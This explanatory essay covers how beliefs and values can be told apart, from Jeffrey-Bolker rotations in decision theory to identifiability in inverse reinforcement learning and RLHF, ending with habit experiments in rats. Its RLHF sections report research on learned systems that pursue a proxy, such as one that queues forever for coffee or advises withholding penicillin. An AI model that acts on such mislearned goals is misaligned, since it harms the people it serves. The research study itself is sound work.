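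One could instead include the weather in the outcome, so that "dry but encumbered in the rain" and "dry but encumbered on a dry day" are different outcomes. This is a natural way to describe what people care about. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* that people value whole histories, including the past and other people's lives, so the distinction between states and consequences has little substance. But Savage's method needs outcomes that can occur in any state, and "dry but encumbered in the rain" cannot occur on a dry day. His theorem already requires the agent to rank some odd options, such as one that guarantees a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

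### Turning beliefs into values in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his proof about desire and belief, avoids these odd options because it replaces separate states and prizes with propositions, each with a desirability V. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Preferences limit what an agent's beliefs could be much more than they do in Savage's theory, but they still leave some freedom.

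Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian utility*, shows where it comes from by multiplying each event's desirability by its probability:

Q(A) = P(A) × V(A)

Nesov calls Q "shouldness". Like probability, Q is additive, so if two events can't both happen, the Q of "one or the other" is the sum of their Qs. We can plot each event as a point with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. The desirability V = Q/P is the slope of the line from the origin to that point, so the agent prefers events with greater slopes.

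Now suppose we replace P and Q with mixtures of the two:

P′ = *a*P + *b*Q
Q′ = *c*P + *d*Q

The new desirability is

V′ = (*c* + *d*V) / (*a* + *b*V)

If *ad* − *bc* is greater than zero, and P′ is positive for every event that had a positive probability, then V′ goes up whenever V goes up, so the agent's ranking of events stays the same. If *b* is zero, only the zero point and the unit of desirability change, as they can for any utility function. If *b* is not zero, the probabilities of some events change too.

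Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, worked out this geometric picture from Nesov's observation, and his colleague Abram Demski wrote it up. One such mixture, which they call a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, turns all the points around the origin by the same angle.

In Demski's example, you can take a left path or a right path and don't know which of two equally likely worlds you are in. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to badlands, worth −1. In R-world, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a village, worth 0.5. You haven't decided which way to go, and your choice is no evidence about which world you are in, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Going left has an expected value of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and going right has an expected value of (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25.

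A turn of 30 degrees anticlockwise gives P′ = 0.866P − 0.5Q and Q′ = 0.5P + 0.866Q. The golden city, for example, moves from the point (0.25, 0.25) to about (0.092, 0.342), so its desirability rises to 3.73. The table gives the results, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
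| Left in L-world (golden city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right in L-world (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left in R-world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right in R-world (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| **Going left** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| **Going right** | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

(Demski puts the difference between the two paths in R-world at 0.9 after the rotation, but it is about 1.45.)

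Left is still better, and the four destinations are still in the same order. But with the new probabilities, your credence in being in L-world is only about 0.25 if you decide to go left and about 0.69 if you decide to go right. Oddly, this means you think the golden city is probably wherever you aren't going. You go left anyway, because the golden city is now so much more desirable than anything else.

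Most people would call these beliefs unreasonable, since choosing a path doesn't affect where the city is and has no obvious connection with it. But that is a judgement about which beliefs make sense, and Jeffrey's axioms concern only preferences.

The rotation cannot go past 45 degrees, where the golden city's probability reaches zero, because the probability would then become negative. A rotation also cannot change the relative probability of two equally desirable events, because P′ = P × (*a* + *b*V) multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. L-world and R-world, for example, both start with a desirability of 0 and are equally likely before and after the rotation. In Jeffrey's theory, we can tell from preferences alone whether two separate events that an agent likes equally are also equally likely. The test is to combine each with a third event that the agent likes more or less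 than them. If the agent is still indifferent between the two combinations, the original events are equally likely. The axiom behind the test is called impartiality, and Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, describes it as a "thin disguise for fair coins".

### Why new evidence doesn't help

The two descriptions still predict the same choice after the agent learns something, even though beliefs respond to evidence and values don't. Suppose you find out that you will not reach the golden city. The left path can now lead only to the swamp, so by the original numbers going left is worth −0.5. Going right is still worth −0.25, so you switch to the right path. By the rotated numbers, going left falls from 0.97 to 0.06 while going right stays at 0.29, so you make the same switch.

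The two descriptions always agree on the agent's preferences after it learns something, provided its basic values stay the same. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* shows that, under this condition, the desirability of A after learning B in Jeffrey's theory is the desirability of "A and B". The agent has already ranked every proposition of that form, and the rotation preserves the whole ranking. Stefánsson and Bradley instead reset the zero point after each piece of news, which Schwarz regards as a mere change of scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The reset subtracts the same amount from every option, so it doesn't help to separate the two descriptions either.

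Mia and Omar would also keep making the same choices after seeing the same evidence. Suppose they both see a barometer reading that is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Mia's credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Omar's rises from 2/3 to 6/7. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4 to Mia, and leaving it is worth 3.5. For Omar, the values are about 2.29 and 2, so they both go back for their umbrellas.

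### What could settle the matter

Savage's assumption is often reasonable. If someone cares how a coin lands only because of the money at stake, $100 is worth the same to them after heads as after tails, so their bets reveal their credences. The assumption is least reliable for the events people care about most, such as a spouse's recovery, and an observer would often most like to know people's beliefs about those events.

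Known odds can also help separate belief from value. If Mia and Omar were each asked to suppose that the chance of rain was 3/4, Mia would take the umbrella, for the reason just given. Omar would leave it, because taking it would be worth 2.5 to him and leaving it 2.75. The supposition gives them the same credence, whereas the barometer reading moves each of them from a different starting point. Any difference in what they choose under the supposition must therefore come from their utilities. In Jeffrey's theory, known odds for a single pair of events are enough. If we know that the agent thinks the golden city and the badlands equally likely, *b* must be zero, since any other value would shift probability from one to the other.

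The drawback is that someone has to know the agent's credences or ask about choices the agent will never face. Tsakas reviews several theories that rely on such hypothetical choices and finds them cumbersome to apply. His own method combines known odds with real bets. He imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may not recover. The husband is in a drug trial, and she knows he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Her bets about the treatment are therefore reliable as long as each bet applies only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't.

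Suppose these bets show that she would be 60 per cent sure he had the drug if he recovered, and 40 per cent sure if he didn't. If *m* is her credence that he will recover, then

0.6*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 0.5

so *m* is 0.5. Her credence that he would recover on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is what she would have believed if there had been no trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, since the bets then carry no information about his recovery. It also fails if the drug has side effects that she minds. Tsakas acknowledges that he has replaced one assumption about her values with another, but the new one is much easier to defend.

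In Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities are also unique if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Every probability must stay positive after the change, so *a* + *b*V must be positive for every event. If V has no limit in either direction, this requires *b* to be zero. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the same contrast geometrically, as one possible direction for probability versus a range of them.

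This answer is mathematically complete but strange, because it makes your credence in rain depend on whether there is a limit to how good or bad things could be for you. An observer who sees only a finite number of your choices could never confirm that there is no limit. Savage's theorem also implies that utility is bounded, as *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* notes, so someone who found his axioms convincing could not use this solution.

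The philosopher James Joyce's theorem, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999), starts from two rankings of propositions instead of one, the first by the agent's preference and the second by how likely the agent thinks they are. Given suitable axioms for both rankings and for how they fit together, exactly one probability function fits them, and utility is fixed apart from its zero point and unit. In Demski's example, knowing whether the agent thinks the badlands more likely than the golden city would be enough to tell the original numbers from the rotated ones. The two are equally likely under the original numbers, while the badlands are almost four times as likely after the rotation.

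Joyce doesn't regard the extra ranking as a drawback. He thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire, partly because doing so forces theorists to make implausibly strong assumptions about preferences. One theory he criticises requires, in effect, an action that would make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life on Earth and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Still, his theorem assumes that we can learn some beliefs in another way, so it doesn't show how to find beliefs in preferences.

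### Is the split only a convention?

Nesov concludes that nothing about P is inherently "epistemic". On this view, probability and utility together record one set of preferences, and the division between them can change without changing those preferences. If an agent is nothing more than its preferences, this seems right, and there is no further fact about whether the walker is Mia or Omar.

The discussion under Dai's post includes two tentative suggestions about why people might still use one particular split. The first is that it saves work, because someone who keeps track of P and a fixed utility function has to update only P when evidence comes in, whereas someone who keeps track of P and Q has to update both. The second is that evolution may have favoured people who shared the same starting beliefs and differed mainly in their utilities, because they could tell one another their conclusions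 without passing on all their evidence.

Both suggestions are speculative, but if either is right, the split between belief and value is more than a convention. A mind that stores credences and updates them without changing its utilities works differently from one that updates two mixed measures, even if both minds always make the same choices.

The other reading of the mathematics is that choices were never the only evidence about belief. In his dissertation *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Richard Bradley treats the freedom in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the familiar problem that behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can't provide the foundations of decision theory. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that fully solving the problem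 of state-dependent utility requires preferences that go beyond choices. Jeffrey's theory already relies on such preferences, since nobody can choose between living in L-world and living in R-world.

A simple case also counts against defining belief by preference, as Savage did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no reason to stake a prize on one event rather than another. That person could surely still think that rain was more likely than snow.

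What people say is one source of further evidence. A defender of the convention view can reply that speaking is also an action, and that Mia's saying "the chance is one half" shows her belief only if she wants to tell the truth. Reactions that people don't choose are harder to explain away. If Omar really has the higher credence in rain, he should be less surprised than Mia when it starts. So the second reading seems more plausible for human beings, because we have evidence about their beliefs that doesn't depend on their preferences.

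The choice of description matters most when someone wants to correct an agent's beliefs and leave its values alone, as Yudkowsky's imagined AI would. If the AI knew that the chance of rain was 3/4 and told Mia and Omar, Mia would take her umbrella and Omar would leave his at home, although they had agreed about everything until then. When a commenter remarked that the choice makes no difference to behaviour, Dai replied that it does under Yudkowsky's proposal. Dai added that if the choice really is arbitrary, that seems to be an argument against the proposal.

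## Can goals be inferred from behaviour when the agent's beliefs are unknown?

Nora walks across town to a café, finds it closed and walks home. She may have wanted coffee and thought the café was open, or she may have known it was closed and wanted the walk. Both explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different predictions. If a friend tells her the opening hours, she will stop going when the café is closed if she wanted coffee, but carry on if she wanted the walk.

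Even complete preferences can fail to separate an ideal agent's beliefs from its values, and someone watching Nora has far less information. People still offer explanations for behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), subjects explained a man's route to lunch without knowing whether his beliefs were accurate. Their explanations included that he wrongly thought a noodle shop was open and that he preferred one doughnut shop to another.

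Sometimes an observer can work out what an agent believed from what it could see. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes an agent that starts in a room where it can see only a Chinese restaurant. It walks two rooms further, sees that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The detour would be pointless if the agent had already known about the closure, but it couldn't have known, so the detour suggests that it likes Japanese food best. This inference is safe because the designers decided what is visible from each room. Nobody knows what Nora had seen in the same way, since she might have looked up the opening hours before she left.

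### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores states or actions, and the program learns a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy would maximise.

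In the basic version of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows how the environment works and assumes that the agent also knows this and acts optimally. Many reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that any behaviour is optimal if every state has the same reward. As with utilities, rescaling all the rewards or adding a constant to them changes only the units.

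A more serious problem is that rewards for quite different things can produce the same behaviour. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in state *s*, let *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) be the probability that the next state is *s*′, and let β be a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Now choose any function *h* that gives each state a number, and set

r′(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β Σₛ′ *h*(*s*′) *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

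The optimal policy is the same for r′ as for r, because over a whole journey the added terms cancel, except for the value of *h* at the starting point, which the agent can't change.

For instance, suppose *h* is higher for places nearer the café. Nora then gets some reward for turning left at her gate, because left leads to the café. She takes the same route as someone who only wants coffee. But if roadworks block the street and the way to the café is now to the right, the person who only wants coffee will turn right, while Nora will still turn left if her reward for doing so is large enough.

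Amin and Singh therefore propose watching the agent in several environments. They prove that if the observer can choose how actions lead to new states, a few environments are enough to recover any non-constant reward function, apart from its units. But the agent has to know how each environment works. If Nora hasn't heard about the roadworks, she will turn left anyway, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she likes turning left.

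A small error about what an agent believes can cause a large error in the goals inferred from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite reward functions are at distance 1. They prove that if the agent plans with different transition probabilities from those the observer assumes, however small the difference, no inference based on the standard models of behaviour can be guaranteed to have an error below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. This is a worst case, and they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which errors shrank as the model of human behaviour became more accurate.

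### Wanting something, or wanting the opposite and planning badly

Real people don't act optimally, so an observer has to work out how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the first of these by a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If *p* is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

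*p*(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the person's policy π into a planner and a reward function.

Define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π

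A rational planner that maximises R and an anti-rational planner that minimises −R therefore behave identically in every situation. Other pairs fit too:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | R | She wants coffee and plans sensibly, given what she believes. |
| −*p* | −R | She wants to avoid coffee but plans as if she wanted it. |
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and would walk to the café anyway. |
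| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take each step for its own sake. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes each step and always does what she dislikes most. |

Any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π. An AI that tried to help Nora on this evidence could not rule out doing very badly. Whatever it did, under some reward function that fits her behaviour, it would fall short of the best possible result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

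Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, and this step takes very little code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short program can build each of the last three pairs in the table from π, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
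3. A pair that matched human judgement would contain more information, because it would have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to count this as a bias and not as a taste.
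4. Changing (*p*, R) to (−*p*, −R) adds only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their own minds about it. One could reasonably object that if people have goals and ways of pursuing them, the shortest description of their behaviour might mention both, in which case the right pair would be about as simple as π. But that would only make the right pair as simple as the absurd ones, or slightly simpler, and the objection doesn't affect the fourth step.

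Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. One example is that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. This rules out the possibility that Nora wants to avoid coffee, but we still can't tell whether she wanted coffee or a walk, because her behaviour would be sensible either way. To tell which, the observer also needs an assumption about what she knew.

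Armstrong and Mindermann's example has the same structure. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose.

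Alice makes the same call in both cases but calculates it differently. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could inspect these steps could tell which goal she had, provided they knew which part of her brain represented "chance of winning". Her other choices, such as what she does when she knows Bob's hand, could also help, but interpreting them also requires normative assumptions.

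### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and sets out what each must assume. Behaviour contains far less information than the rewards and beliefs that produce it. With 10 states and 3 actions, describing a policy takes 20 independent numbers, while describing the rewards and beliefs behind it takes about 300.

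Researchers usually identify preferences by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happens. They also need to know the discount factor and either the general form of the reward function or the reward for one action in every state. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the model may still fit past behaviour perfectly but make false predictions about new situations.

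Suppose the café is open on nine days out of ten, at random. Under rational expectations, Nora is 90 per cent sure it is open, so wanting coffee explains the trip and the closed door was bad luck. But if the café never opens on Mondays and she goes there every Monday, the assumption implies that she knows it will be closed. The researcher then has to conclude that she likes the walk, even if she has misread the sign.

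Some newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning are "model-free", meaning they learn from recorded events without estimating how the environment works. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. The assumption may do little harm where people know their surroundings well. For example, researchers at Google inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

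Researchers can also assume the rewards and infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust's example is a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can use the directions in which players serve to infer how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. The assumption about rewards is plausible in professional tennis, but if a player also wanted to save energy for later games, researchers using this method would mistake that desire for a strange belief about serving.

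Some predictions hold even when neither beliefs nor rewards are known. In the standard model,

log(π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*′|*s*)) = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*′)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing *a* in state *s*, and Q is the total value the person expects from an action, including everything that follows. (Units are chosen so that the usual amount of random variation in choices equals 1.) Suppose Nora walks to the café on three Mondays out of four. The walk is then worth log 3, or about 1.1, more to her than staying at home. If this Monday's walk alone were worth 1.1 less to her, she would be equally likely to go or stay. This is true whether she wants coffee or exercise, and whether or not she is right about the opening hours.

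But her behaviour after reading the opening hours would depend on why she values the walk. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and by van der Laan and colleagues, showing that only some important predictions can be made without knowing such reasons.

### Learning from comparisons

Many AI developers learn what people want by asking them to compare examples of behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In robotics and games, the examples are often short clips, or "partial trajectories", which are sequences of states and actions that stop before the task is finished. To interpret a choice between two clips, the system needs a model of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three:

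| Model | Score of a clip | What it assumes about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σₜ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | Beliefs don't affect choices. |
| Cumulative advantage | Σₜ [Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − V(*s*ₜ)] | The person knows how the environment works. |
| Bootstrapped return | Σₜ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + V(*s*_T) | The person has beliefs, which may be false. |

In the second row, V is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, so the score measures how close each action was to the best one available. In the third row, V(*s*_T) is the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow the clip's last state. In all three models, people usually choose the clip with the higher score.

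Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that has to reach treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. In clip A, it takes one step left, to the edge of a grid. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. A has the higher partial return because it contains fewer steps. Yet someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer A.

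Suppose a person chooses A because of this false belief. A system that uses cumulative advantage and is given the true layout models the person as knowing it too, so it infers a large reward at the left edge. A system that uses bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to a high estimate V at the left edge and leave the reward at the treasure.

It can do this because rewards count at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice depends only on what happened along the way. If Nora compares two routes to the café door, her answer shows whether she minds hills, whatever she believes about the opening hours. Clips can also show outcomes, such as Nora drinking a coffee or standing at a locked door, but inverse reinforcement learning uses only people's actions, which may not show whether they got what they wanted.

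Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first clip to the one they imagine following the second. Under these assumptions, if r and V fit all the person's choices, then r ranks whole futures as the person does, even if the imagined futures are unrealistic.

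This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it is a normative assumption that people usually choose the clip they prefer. If someone reliably picked the clip they liked less, the same choices would indicate the opposite preferences.

In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two artificial "humans" both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The system recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

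The method depends on people choosing as the model describes. Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three models reliably recovers people's goals if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs.

### How a mistake becomes a preference

Later experiments with people support the idea that beliefs affect comparisons, though they don't test whether the bootstrapped model can recover real people's goals. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well enough to stay on it. In the study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, training usually worked best when those beliefs were close to what the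 agent would actually be able to do.

The partial return model also did poorly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Even when the researchers had trained people to follow it, the model often failed to recover a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour. Adding more comparisons helped, so the choice of clips was partly responsible. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people need to understand only how the environment responds to the policy they are judging, but someone who is wrong about a café's opening hours may not understand even that.

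Confusing value with reward can do damage even when people's beliefs are correct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. They prove that if people choose by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, a system that assumes they choose by partial return will learn the value V instead of the reward r, and so treat an instrumental value as a terminal one.

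Their main example has three states and can be adapted to the café. Suppose a coffee is worth 100, each minute in the queue is worth −1, and getting back to the queue after a coffee takes 100 minutes on average. Queueing for a minute and drinking the coffee for a minute then earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per minute. Now suppose the system has learned to value each minute in the queue at 5, because queues lead to coffee. By its learned values, drinking the coffee earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per minute, while staying in the queue earns 5. It therefore queues forever, and its true reward is −1 per minute. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result if the final reward is large enough and rare enough. They expect similar failures in more complex environments but have proved the result only for this simple one.

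False beliefs make matters worse, because what the system learns to pursue may not be a means to what people want. The relative who thinks that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, asked to compare two pieces of medical advice, prefers the one that says to withhold the drug. A system that treats her choice as a reward for the advice will learn that she wants her sister to go without penicillin. Even if the system knows that the drug would probably save her sister, it may still advise against it, because its training rewarded the advice and not the recovery. If she had instead compared two outcomes, with her sister alive in one and dead in the other, her mistake about penicillin would not have affected her answer.

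## Do learning systems store beliefs and values separately?

Engineers can inspect what a learning program stores, whereas nobody can tell from Nora's walk whether she wanted coffee. Reinforcement learning has two main designs. One stores something like beliefs separately from something like values, and the other mixes them.

A model-based agent stores a transition model, which predicts the state that will follow each action, and a reward function, which scores the states. It uses both to choose the course of action with the highest predicted total reward. The transition model is like a belief because its predictions can be wrong. The reward function is like a value because changing it changes what the agent pursues, even if the agent's predictions stay the same.

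A model-free agent stores only Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well afterwards. It takes the action with the highest Q. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* compares this to a cache that records which action yields the most reward but not which state it leads to. A Q of 5 could come from a certain reward of 5 or from an even chance of 10, and the agent doesn't record which. But a model-free agent can act quickly and with little computation, whereas planning many steps ahead is slow and takes a lot of computation, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* points out.

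Q, which researchers call a "value function", is a prediction of future reward, not a terminal value. It can be too high or too low, and experience corrects it. A high Q for joining a queue may mean only that coffee usually follows. The nearest thing to a terminal value is the reward function, and a model-free agent doesn't contain one. It receives rewards from outside as numbers and learns to predict them. Like the hen's food call, a Q both indicates what to expect and moves the agent to act.

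### A maze with two turnings

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. The left passage leads to a room with boxes A and B, and the right passage leads to a room with boxes C and D. The rewards are 10 for A, 2 for B, 6 for C and 0 for D. With enough practice, both kinds of agent learn to go left and open A, but they store different things:

| | Model-based agent | Model-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | left leads to A and B; right leads to C and D | Q(left) = 10; Q(right) = 6 |
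| In the rooms | each choice opens the matching box | Q(A) = 10; Q(B) = 2; Q(C) = 6; Q(D) = 0 |
| Rewards | A 10, B 2, C 6, D 0 | nothing stored |

Now someone replaces the food in A with worse food, worth 1, and puts the agent straight into the box to try it. The model-based agent changes one number in its reward function. Going left can now earn at most 2, while going right can earn 6, so the agent turns right on its next run.

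The model-free agent has nowhere to record what it found, because it has not taken any of the actions whose Qs it stores. It goes left again. Suppose that after each step it moves the Q for that step halfway towards the reward it received plus the best Q available in the next state:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + ½[*r* + max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

It then makes three more trips to A before it changes course:

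| Run | Q(left) at the start | Q(right) at the start | Choice | Q(A) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | left, then A | 5.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | left, then A | 3.25 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 6 | left, then A | 2.125 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6 | right, then C | 2.125 |

Q(left) stays at 10 after the first run because the agent updates it on entering the room, before opening A. A fall in Q(left) would look the same if the food were as good as ever but the left passage now led somewhere else.

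Some designs fall between the two. An agent with a "successor representation" records where each action eventually takes it, given its present habits, and stores rewards separately. When the reward in A drops to 1, this agent turns right at once, because it has recorded that left leads to A. If the reward in D rises from 0 to 20 instead, a full planner would turn right and open D. The successor agent has always opened C after turning right, so it still expects only 6 from turning right and goes left for 10. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that animals may use such a system. If so, an animal could respond sensibly to a change in its food without planning each step.

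### Rats that go off their food

Psychologists can run a similar test on animals. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away and held sessions in which the rats got free pellets for 15 minutes. After each session, they injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session, the rats in that group ate no pellets. The next day, the researchers put the lever back, but pressing it produced no pellets.

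The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start of the test. A purely model-free learner would have begun at its old rate, because it had never pressed the lever and then received a pellet it disliked. The test had to withhold the pellets, because otherwise such a learner could have adjusted its rate during the test. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* represents this procedure, called outcome devaluation, as a change in the food's reward from 1 to −1. The effects of pressing the lever stay the same, so the procedure changes the value but not the belief.

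A rat that falls ill after drinking something may keep working for it until it tastes it again. In later experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then fell ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. The others apparently had to drink it again to learn that they no longer liked it. This complicates the comparison between a reward function and a desire, because the value that guides a rat's plan can be out of date, much as a belief can.

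Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that one food can also affect two actions differently. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight received the injection straight after a session with sucrose. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had found too long to put rats off the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second much less. (The test statistic for that difference was 11.9, and anything above about 4.6 counts as significant at the 5 per cent level.)

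In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Those rats performed the first action less, but the second action did not change. Balleine and colleagues think that earlier actions depend on the value the rat has learned from tasting, while actions close to the food depend on a Pavlovian process, in which cues associated with the food directly encourage or discourage a response. If they are right, a rat may not have a single level of desire for sucrose at a given moment.

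### What persistence after long training means

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 lever presses rewarded with pellets with rats that had made 500. Giving the rats an aversion to the pellets greatly reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second. Psychologists call it a habit when an animal keeps pressing after it stops wanting the reward.

The current value of the pellets no longer controlled the overtrained rats' pressing, but this doesn't show that the rats still wanted the pellets. A rat might still have a belief about the lever and a dislike of the pellets, and use both in other situations. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain has both kinds of system and follows whichever is more reliable at the time. A planner can do well after little experience, whereas stored action values become reliable only with practice. The effects of brain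 damage give some support to the idea of separate systems. According to *Predictive representations*, damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stops rats from adjusting when a reward changes, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjust even after long training.

But long training does not always produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many experiments did not find this effect, including a classic study in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods. The evidence for this effect is weaker still in humans. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, people reported that their responses felt more automatic with more repetition, but they were no more likely to respond out of habit.

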